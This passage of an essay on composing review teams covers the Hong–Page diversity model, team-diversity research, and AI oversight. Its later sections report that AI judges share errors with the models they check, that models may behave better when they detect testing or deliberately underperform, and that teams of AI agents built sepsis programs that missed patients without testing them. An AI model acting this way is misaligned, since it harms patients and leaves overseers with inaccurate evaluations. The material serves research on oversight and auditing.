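2. From wherever it now is, it tries 7 places, then 12, then 3 again, and so on.
3. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

An agent's score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 possible starts. The "best" team consists of the nine or ten agents with the highest scores on that ring, while the computer draws the random team from all 1,320 agents. In each team, the first agent searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until no agent can improve the solution.

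A ring of ten solutions, with two step sizes for each agent, is small enough to follow by hand.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 55 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 90 | 10 |

Agent (2, 6) starts at position 2, worth 55. It moves two steps to position 4, worth 60. Position 10, six steps further on, is worth only 10, so the agent stays where it is. It then moves another two steps to position 6, worth 75. From there it can reach only positions 2 and 8, which are both worse, so it stops. Agent (6, 2) cannot help, because it checks the same two positions in the opposite order. Agent (1, 3) finds a value of only 50 one step away, but three steps take it to position 9, worth 90, the best solution on the ring.

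Agent (1, 3) is the weakest of the three when working alone, averaging 70 over the ten starting points, while the others each average 82.5. But (2, 6) and (6, 2) take only even steps, so they can never reach position 9 from an even position, and they still average 82.5 as a pair. If either of them works with (1, 3), the team always reaches 90.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports that, on the full ring, Hong and Page's random teams of ten scored 94.53 and their teams of the best individual performers scored 92.56. Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine. Their random teams scored 94.82 on average and the teams of best performers 92.53, and the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. The random teams' advantage is therefore reliable in the model, but it is only about two points.

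Teams of the best agents lose because their members are too alike. On one ring, the nine best agents all used step sizes 4 and 12, and together used only five of the twelve step sizes. Nine random agents would use about eleven. Page gave the same explanation in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), saying that people who are best at a problem tend to approach it similarly, so they may not make a very effective group.

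### The theorem

The theorem is meant to explain why this happens. Romaniega lists ten assumptions behind it, some of which Hong and Page left unstated. In plain words:

1. All the problem solvers value each solution in the same way.
2. There is exactly one best solution.
3. No two solutions are equally good.
4. No solver ever exchanges a solution for a worse one.
5. A solver gains nothing by going over its own answer again.
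6. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
7. For every solution except the best, at least one solver would move on from it.
8. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
9. Team members take turns, and stop only when none of them can move on.
10. There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of kinds of solver, each with some chance of being drawn at random. Under its assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ for which N₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the N₁ best solvers out of N drawn at random.

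The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with dice. In her example, there are six kinds of solver, kind 1 is the best, and 50 rolls of a die determine a team of 50. The chance that any kind is missing is less than one in a thousand. If all six are present, then by assumptions 3, 4 and 7 somebody can improve on any solution short of the best, so the team always finds the best one.

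If we roll the die 10,000 times and pick the 50 best solvers from the results, the team will be 50 copies of kind 1, because about 1,667 of the rolls will be ones. These copies do no better together than a single copy (assumption 5), and a single copy sometimes fails (assumption 6), so the random team wins. With enough rolls, both outcomes become as close to certain as we like.

### Thompson's objections to the theorem

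Thompson found that the theorem was false as published, because it lacked assumption 3. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move the team back and forth between the two without improving. The gap was easy to repair, and Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added a sufficient condition in his 2007 book, *The Difference*.

The more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. It compares a team containing every kind of solver with a team containing only one kind, after assuming that the first always succeeds and the second sometimes fails. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reply that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises, and that this one still surprises people who trust experts. Landemore has long used the theorem to argue for democracy. The reply is partly fair, since an obvious proof can still correct a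 common mistake. But it does not help anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a real team, because real teams are not made up of identical solvers.

A small example from Romaniega shows how much depends on the clones. It has three solvers and four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table gives the solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
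|---|---|---|---|
| a (worth 0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (worth 0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (worth 0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (worth 1) | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best, averaging 0.75, while the other two average about 0.69. Fifty copies of solver 1 still average 0.75. All three solvers together always reach d, because solver 2 gets the team from b to c and solver 1 gets it from c to d. Solvers 2 and 3 average 0.81 as a pair, so two weaker solvers can beat any number of copies of the best one.

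But suppose there is only one of each solver, and a manager must hire two. If the manager takes the best solver and tosses a coin between the other two, the pair averages 0.875, while a pair chosen at random averages 0.854. Without clones, choosing by ability does slightly better in this example.

Romaniega also proves a theorem of the same form as Hong and Page's, without clones, in which ability beats diversity. It too depends on its assumptions, so it is no better as evidence about real teams, but it shows that the mathematics can support either slogan.

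Thompson also argued that the theorem has nothing to do with the simulation, and this objection also holds up. In the version Thompson tested, step sizes ran up to 20. An agent at the second-best solution can improve only if the best one is at most 20 places ahead, which happens on about 1% of random rings of 2,000. On the other 99%, every agent gets stuck at the second-best solution and assumption 7 fails. The theorem therefore cannot explain the simulation's result, though that result may still be right.

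### Replies by Kuehn and Page

Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in 2017, arguing that Thompson's mathematical criticisms were wrong, misleading or beside the point, and that they showed little understanding of how social scientists use mathematics. Social scientists often build artificial models to show that something is possible, and these models don't have to describe any real team. On this view, the clones are an acceptable simplification, like the frictionless surfaces in a physics textbook.

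Page gave a similar reply in 2015. In a passage that Landemore and Sakai quote, he said it would be impossible to prove that diverse groups of people always outperform groups of the best, and that he and Hong had only identified "sufficient conditions for a result to hold".

Both replies defend the theorem better than what Page had said about it. In *The Difference*, Page called the claim that diversity trumps ability true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true" and told employers choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants to keep the theorem in mind. Thompson pointed out that an employer could apply the theorem only by making many copies of each applicant. The theorem therefore doesn't support Page's advice, though the advice may still be good.

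### Randomness or diversity

Thompson also objected to the simulation. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, so the random teams may have won because of their randomness rather than their diversity. To test this, Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. They all did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

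Kuehn thought this the most valuable part of Thompson's critique, at least for people who use the theorem to defend democracy, but it has held up worse than the rest. Hong and Page's measure compares two agents position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three steps. The two agents that got stuck together on the small ring, (2, 6) and (6, 2), therefore get the highest possible diversity score. Landemore and Sakai report that the philosopher Daniel Singer found that a team can get the maximum score and still use only about 60% of the available step sizes.

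Singer suggested measuring *coverage* instead, the share of all the step sizes that at least one team member has. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, selected teams without randomness to get as much coverage as possible. These teams did significantly better than random ones. Random selection had helped only because it is an easy way to get coverage.

### Problems where experts win

In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so an agent that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore think "luckiest" describes the top agents better than "best". They expect a real expert to do well on new problems of the same kind. For example, somebody who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's.

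They therefore made the rings smoother by giving random values to only some solutions and connecting those values with straight slopes. They called the average number of places between these solutions the smoothing factor. On smooth rings, agents that did well on one ring tended to do well on others. With a smoothing factor of 1, for example, almost all the top agents could take single steps, which let them climb any slope to its peak.

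Random teams won below a smoothing factor of about 4, and teams of the best individuals won above it. The margin was tiny. At a factor of 6, the teams of the best individuals scored 0.760 out of 1 and the random teams scored 0.756.

Random teams could regain the lead under other conditions. At a smoothing factor of 8, they did so when step sizes ran up to 24 instead of 12. They also did better in larger teams, and when all members searched from the same point at once and the team adopted the best result. Teams that mixed top agents with random ones often beat teams made up entirely of either kind. Landemore and Sakai cite a related study in which the ideal team of nine for smoother rings was 80–90% experts if members took turns, but about half experts if they searched at the same time.

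Reijula and Kuorikoski agree that the random ring has no pattern for a more able agent to use. They also noticed that nearly half of random teams of ten have all twelve step sizes between them. Such a team can try every step available to any agent, so selecting steps cleverly can't do much better. Trying everything is possible with twelve steps, but no review team can try every possible test on an AI system.

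To give more able agents a chance, they added a "stairway" to the ring, a series of rising values that an agent with the right steps could climb. Teams of the best individuals then won when teams were small and the stairway required few different steps. Random teams had a slight advantage when teams were large and the stairway was complicated.

Reijula and Kuorikoski also tried a model from an earlier paper by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a row of yes-or-no choices and each agent can reverse certain choices. They found no consistent difference between random teams and teams of the best agents. This isn't strong evidence against diversity, because an extra agent hardly widens the search in that model.

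Landemore and Sakai reviewed 20 years of work on the model. All seven of the later simulation studies they examined closely found that diverse teams won on random rings. The five that also tried more predictable problems generally found that the best individuals matched or beat random teams when members took turns. However, five of the seven studies used versions of Singer's program, and the other two were both by Reijula and Kuorikoski. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be, because studies that share code or researchers can share the same errors.

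The claim that holds up is much narrower than "diversity beats ability". Random teams can beat teams of the best individuals if success on one problem poorly predicts success on the next and the random team is large enough to include most of the useful methods.

### How much applies to AI review

Hong and Page's agents search for one good solution, and the team keeps only the best it finds, whereas reviewers need to keep every real fault they find. Finding a serious bias in a welfare model does not make it safe to miss a second. The formula for the chance that both reviewers miss a fault is therefore a better guide to this kind of review than Hong and Page's ring model.

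Reviewers do sometimes work like a relay, though. When METR asked how Anthropic had trained its model, the company went back to records that METR could not see, so each needed the other to make progress.

Teams in the model also have an advantage over reviewers because every agent sees the same, correct value for each solution. When one agent finds a better solution, the others accept it immediately. A reviewer who reports a fault may be wrong, and somebody has to check. Reviewers may not even agree on what counts as an improvement. Amsterdam's analysts thought that Smart Check got better when its mistakes were spread more evenly, but the Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant in the first place. Such disagreement violates the theorem's first assumption. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* models researchers who judge results by different standards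 and finds that they sometimes reach more satisfying results than researchers who share one standard. Disagreement about values may therefore be useful too, but Hong and Page's result does not support that claim.

Coverage is the most useful idea to take from the dispute. An organisation can compare how candidates would examine a system before anyone knows its faults, so it doesn't need to choose reviewers at random. If four candidates would test the system on past cases and a fifth would interview the people it scores, the fifth is probably worth including. But a person who knows an unusual method may still be bad at it, a possibility the mathematical model leaves out because its agents can carry out every step perfectly.

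How much individual skill should count depends on whether it carries over from one system to the next. It probably does for tests such as comparing error rates between groups, which Raji and Buolamwini repeated on two more companies' software. It may carry over less well to new kinds of misbehaviour in frontier models, where last year's most successful evaluator could have been lucky. Nobody seems to have measured how well skill carries over in AI review.

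Review teams also tend to be small; six people examined DeepMind's safety case. Grim and colleagues found that smaller teams gain more from choosing the best individuals, so it seems sensible to start with skilled reviewers and then look for someone competent who uses methods they lack.

The simulation is weakest as an argument about demographic diversity. In *Making the Difference*, Page used the same reasoning about diverse "tools" to explain why corporate spending on diversity training and outreach makes business sense. But the simulated agents differ only in their step sizes and have no age, sex or ethnicity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse one kind of diversity with another. A pair of reviewers may differ in ethnicity yet use identical methods because they took the same course, or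 share an ethnicity and have nothing in common professionally.

A person's background can still affect what they think to test, as it did for Buolamwini with face analysis. Researchers have to study people to find out how often that happens and whether it makes a group more accurate.

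## Experiments with mixed groups of people and of AI reviewers

Researchers have compared mixed teams with uniform ones since at least 1961. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 615 reports of such comparisons, more than four times as many as any earlier review they list. They searched in 13 languages and registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose methods after seeing the results.

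On average, they found almost no effect.

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with team performance | Chance that a more diverse team is also a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Profession, years in the job | 0.042 | 51.3% |

The last column shows each correlation as the chance that a team from the more diverse half is also in the better-performing half, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. If diversity made no difference, the chance would be 50%. Wallrich and colleagues decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.1 (a chance of about 53%) would be too small to matter, and all three correlations were clearly below that threshold.

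The correlations vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, or chances of roughly 45% to 57%. Diversity therefore goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse in others, but it is hard to say which. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. Correlations were also higher for cognitive and job-related diversity when tasks were complex, and for diversity in general in countries where people defer less to authority. The average stayed below 0.1 under all of these conditions. How long a team had worked together, and how closely, made little difference.

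These studies are a poor guide to AI review, although one might expect results towards the upper end because review is complex and more like research than assembly-line work. Nearly half of the studies concerned management teams, and some of those measured performance by the company's profits, which depend on many other things. Most of the results on cognitive diversity came from differences in education, which may have little to do with whether one reviewer tests code while another interviews claimants. Too few studies recorded whether team members felt safe speaking up, which could matter a great deal to a reviewer who disagrees with the rest.

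The demographic figure may also be too high, because significant negative results for demographic diversity appeared in published work only about a third as often as Wallrich and colleagues' model predicted.

The averages may be small because diversity has opposite effects that roughly cancel out. Different people bring different knowledge, but they may trust each other less. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that more demographically diverse teams tend to have more "social categorization", the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them".

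Business writers often say that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that the study behind this figure compared diverse teams with individuals, so it can't show that a diverse team makes better decisions than a uniform one.

### When each member knows something different

Members of a review panel usually know different facts. An engineer may have seen the training data, while a caseworker may have seen the letters that claimants misread. Psychologists have studied a difficult version of this, the *hidden profile*, in which each member's facts point to the wrong answer and only the combined facts point to the right one.

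*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three jurors. All three know the same two pieces of evidence against the suspect, and each also knows a different piece of evidence in the suspect's favour. Every juror sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three vote guilty, although together they have two reasons to convict and three to acquit. Because the vote is unanimous, no voting rule can correct this, and the jurors have to tell each other what they know.

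People often fail to pool facts that only some of them know. A meta-analysis of 65 experiments by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups facing a hidden profile, where the relevant facts are split between members, were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, clinical teams also made significantly more wrong diagnoses when the facts were split in this way. One reason, described in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, is that people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that everybody already knows.

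Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In 19 groups, every member had all the information. The other groups faced a hidden profile and differed in which candidates their members preferred before the discussion.

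| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everybody preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everybody had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One of the groups that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. A lone dissenter helped about as much as three people with three different opinions.

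The evidence that disagreement alone helps is fairly weak, since it rests on the difference between two successes and twelve. In the first hidden-profile experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 12% of groups designed to disagree found the best answer, compared with 24% of groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the 1985 method did not reliably produce the intended disagreement. Even in their own experiment, about three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed, but none of whom was initially right, still chose badly.

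The experiment supports looking for reviewers who reach different conclusions, whatever their backgrounds. Three engineers can disagree about a system, and an engineer, a lawyer and a caseworker can all approve it for the same bad reason. The experiment also supports looking for good reviewers, since having one member who was already right produced the largest improvement among the hidden-profile groups.

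### Racially mixed juries

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) studied demographic diversity more directly, using 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most participants came from a real jury pool. Fifteen juries had four White and two Black members, and the other fourteen were all White. Each jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a verdict.

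The mixed juries discussed more of the 46 main facts of the case, 30.5 on average compared with 25.9. They also made fewer factual errors, 4.1 compared with 7.3, and left fewer uncorrected.

Most of the difference between the mixed and all-White juries came from the White jurors, rather than from Black jurors contributing facts the others had missed. White jurors on mixed juries each raised 5.3 new facts on average, compared with 4.3 for White jurors on all-White juries and 4.7 for Black jurors. White jurors also made fewer mistakes on mixed juries than on all-White ones.

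Serving on a mixed jury seems to have made the White jurors more careful. The formula for the faults that two reviewers both miss leaves out this effect, because it treats each reviewer's abilities as fixed. A reviewer who finds no new faults might still be worth having, because colleagues check their own claims more thoroughly when that reviewer is present.

Sommers could not test whether mixed juries reach better verdicts, because only one of the 29 juries convicted, twelve could not agree within the hour, and nobody knew the right answer. The mixed juries talked about 12 minutes longer, which gave them more time to raise facts but also to make mistakes. The people who counted the facts and errors could see which juries were mixed, but did not know what Sommers expected to find.

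JOP Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes a later mock-jury study, which found that deliberating with more diverse peers changed some individuals' minds. The researchers warn that those changes may not carry over into the group's decision. Likewise, an organisation that appoints a more varied review panel could get a better discussion but still approve the same systems as before.

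### Programmers who make the same errors

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of facts found in a job application. Some engineers received training data that represented the population well, and others received data with realistic gaps. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

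Bad data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased programs. The same was true of engineers who scored low on a psychological test for unconscious bias about gender and careers. The experiment doesn't support hiring a woman to review a system on the assumption that she will notice bias against women.

However, the errors of engineers from the same demographic group tended to be correlated, especially when the engineers were of the same sex. Two men's programs were more likely to err in the same direction about the same people. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, although the women's programs were no more accurate on their own.

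Suppose that two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions will typically be wrong by about 7.1 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be wrong by about 8.7. (These figures are invented, and the real correlations may have been much smaller.)

This is the clearest evidence here that demographic differences can reduce shared errors. But it concerns numerical predictions, which can be averaged in a way that lists of faults cannot. The engineers were also writing programs rather than reviewing them, and people who write different programs may still overlook the same problems in someone else's.

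The experiment also tested some cheaper remedies. Reminding engineers that algorithms can be biased made their predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Technical advice on correcting the data reduced bias in the predictions of engineers who understood it. But most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

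### Who calls an AI system's output unsafe

Companies pay people to rate chatbots' answers for safety and to red-team the chatbots. These people's backgrounds and attitudes affect what they report. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate how offensive social media posts were, and also measured the raters' attitudes. Raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts offensive, and more likely to object to harmless posts written in African American English.

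In 2024 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published STAR, a method for red teaming that takes such differences into account. When an attack aimed to make a chatbot produce harmful statements about a particular group, the researchers had both members and non-members of that group rate the result. Members were more likely to say the chatbot had broken the rules. When two raters disagreed, a third person read their reasons and then decided.

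Raters who disagree with the majority may have noticed something that the others missed. For example, a chatbot's answer might contain an insult that only people from one region recognise. Once somebody explains the word, the other raters will probably agree that the answer is offensive. The rater who spotted the fault was right, even if outvoted ten to one.

Raters can understand an answer in the same way and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Two raters might both understand a joke about religion, but only one might think a chatbot should tell it. More information will not settle this disagreement. Counting the rater who accepts the joke as having missed a problem would make the other look like a better reviewer, even though the two only disagree about what the rules should be.

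One way to tell these cases apart is to show each rater the other's reasons and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, somebody had probably missed something. The test can mislead, because people also give in to pressure or refuse to admit mistakes.

Sommers's jurors disagreed about both facts and judgment. Anybody could check a juror's account of the evidence against the video, but the reasons for different votes were harder to identify. Before any discussion, 51% of White jurors on all-White juries wanted to convict, compared with 34% of White jurors on mixed juries and 23% of Black jurors. Some of that gap may have come from prejudice or from misreading the evidence, and some from different views of how much doubt is reasonable. The votes alone don't show how much each contributed.

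Most collections of safety ratings keep only the majority's answer, which makes the problem worse. In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released one that preserves the disagreement. It includes 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by the same 123 Americans of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. A designer can use it to see whether a conversation troubled 20% of raters across all groups or nearly everyone in one small group, but still has to decide whose view should prevail.

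### AI systems that judge other AI systems

AI models now produce far more text and code than people can check, so companies increasingly use other models to check it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the checkers make the same mistakes as the models they check.

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. The method that Goel and colleagues started from compares the agreement actually observed with the agreement expected by chance:

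similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they should match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The second model would get right only 45% of the questions that the first got wrong, compared with 90% if their mistakes were unrelated.

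Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

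An AI judge from another company may still make mistakes similar to those of the model it reviews. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. If each had picked a wrong option at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but accurate models from different companies also made similar errors.

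The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem. Exam writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, so two strangers would also pick the same one more than a third of the time. Neither study shows that models are more alike than human experts with similar training.

Kim and colleagues also showed how shared mistakes distort a judge's marks. A judge that relies on its own answers passes mistakes it would have made itself and fails correct answers to questions it gets wrong. It therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. This is a serious weakness if a company wants an older, trusted model to check a newer one.

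Shared errors can hurt people even when no model is judging another. In a simulation with real CVs, Kim and colleagues had 20 employers each use a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of them may have been poorly qualified rather than wrongly rejected. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not count on the next employer's model to select them.

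Both studies used models that are now well out of date and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, today's models may be more alike. They may also be better at checking. A judge that can run a program or look up a source has evidence beyond its own memory, so it could catch a mistake it would have made itself. Still, more recent experiments on AI-written programs found that using different models removed only some of the shared failures.

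### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also review each other's work while they build something together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment tested ways of organising reviewers, not the value of having reviewers who differ.

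In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but they could not meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and discharging everyone else would have cost $1,445 per patient.

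Teams generally sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

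Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. They gave the agents a group chat, had them review each other's work, assigned a separate reviewer to each programmer, and told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

Naming one programmer as the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it, worked better. This approach was even more reliable when the project manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work.

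| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 percentage points (possibly chance) |
| Safety specification only | 15 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety lead only | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |

These figures combine the results for five models. The safety lead alone had uneven results on two of them. On the news task, even the lead and the specification together only partly closed the gap for one model.

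The likely explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several people could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did notice patients coming to harm, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, often because it lay outside their assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that differences in testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task. This explanation fitted the news task much less well.

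Another Claude model read the agents' records to decide which agents had tested or noticed what. It had to support its decisions with quotations, but it knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its reading. The sepsis results don't depend on that model's judgement, because the researchers measured them on test patients.

How many missed sepsis cases to accept in order to save money is partly a question of values, so a team that spent less was not necessarily wrong. But any team that didn't check how many patients the program would miss made a mistake, whatever its values.

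### Procedures for combining reviewers

Reviewers should probably write down their findings before they talk, as the team that examined DeepMind's safety case did. Otherwise, the first confident speaker may talk the others out of a doubt worth discussing. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results suggest that such doubts are valuable. But none of the experiments described here compared panels that wrote first with panels that did not, so this recommendation still rests mostly on argument.

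Sommers's mixed juries did better partly because people were more careful in each other's company. Reviewers who only send in separate reports might lose that benefit. Working separately and then meeting would be a sensible compromise, but it hasn't been tested.

At the meeting, reviewers should go through their evidence before they give verdicts, starting with facts that only one of them has. Every group in which all the members had all the information chose the best candidate, which is strong evidence for sharing facts. There is weaker evidence that a panel can get people to share them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wrote in 2006 that attempts to help groups solve hidden profiles had not been very successful. Where confidentiality allows, it may be safer to give every reviewer the whole file than to rely on the discussion.

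If everybody agrees from the start, the panel could ask one member to argue the other side. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews which found that devil's advocates improve group decisions, perhaps only because they give the discussion some structure. A reviewer who really disagrees is better evidence that there is something to discuss.

The final report should include any remaining dissent and the reasons for it, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants when several evaluators examine a company. The experiments show that disagreement can improve a discussion, but not that publishing it helps afterwards. Even without that evidence, there is good reason to publish dissent, because readers can later check objections that a unanimous summary would leave out.

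For disagreements about values, the report should also record who objected and how many did, and leave the decision to someone accountable for it. This recommendation, too, is based on argument rather than experimental evidence.

One named person should make sure somebody follows up every finding. The experimental evidence for this comes from AI agents built by a single company, and people may not behave the same way. But human reviewers do lose track of things, as the DeepMind review team did with some of its early doubts.

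Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead could also rewrite the system. An independent reviewer should not do this, because they would then be checking their own work. It would be better for one person on the review panel to track the findings and for someone in the company to be responsible for fixing them.

Organisations should choose AI reviewers by testing which faults each one misses, since coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will miss different faults. They can plant known faults in a system and see which ones each model finds. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. Some of those answers have to come from people or direct tests, because a second AI judge may share the first one's mistakes.

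## Access, legal duties and the power to act on findings

The Dutch ombudsman was independent of the tax authority and rightly criticised it in 2017, but the wider problem continued. Suppose an honest, independent reviewer examines a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in 3 of every 100 conversations. Independence alone won't get the chatbot fixed. The reviewer also needs enough access to discover the problem and a standard for how many dangerous answers are too many. The findings have to reach people who would act on them, such as doctors or a regulator. If the company still does nothing, somebody must be able to make it repair or withdraw the chatbot.

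### What reviewers can learn from different kinds of access

A reviewer who sees only a system's outputs can still measure how often it fails. If each conversation goes wrong with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer in 3% of conversations, a reviewer who tested 100 conversations would have a 95% chance of finding the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru likewise needed only outputs to expose the errors in face analysis. But if the chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, the reviewer would have only a 1% chance of finding it in 100 conversations, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A company that limits how many questions a reviewer can ask may therefore keep rare failures out of the report without hiding anything else.

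Reviewers also see outputs only from the version they are using. If the chatbot has a filter that blocks risky answers, a reviewer who cannot switch it off won't learn what the model would recommend if the filter failed. A model may also behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested, which was one of METR's concerns about Claude.

Internal documents and staff can reveal how a company makes decisions and what it already knows. METR learned from Anthropic's answers that training might have put pressure on Claude's written reasoning. It could hardly have established this by questioning Claude. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power, and to interview staff about anything that wasn't written down.

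The weakness of this evidence is that the company produces it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which reviews research on audits in other fields for lessons about AI, cites an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits that had missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. Surprise visits help with this. Patients at 205 English hospitals thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods.

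With access to the model itself, reviewers can examine its *weights* (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity as it answers. They can remove its safeguards, train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears, and look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on tests. They can also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

Even complete access to a model reveals little about the company that runs it. A reviewer might establish that a model can write working malware without knowing whether the staff would notice if it did. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole company by one part of it. The audited chatbot might be the best behaved of several, or the company might relax the chatbot's filter a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A company with a well-defended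 public service may keep the model's weights on a poorly defended server, where a thief could copy them and run the model with no filter.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far people should trust an audit.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
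| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a system, some documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
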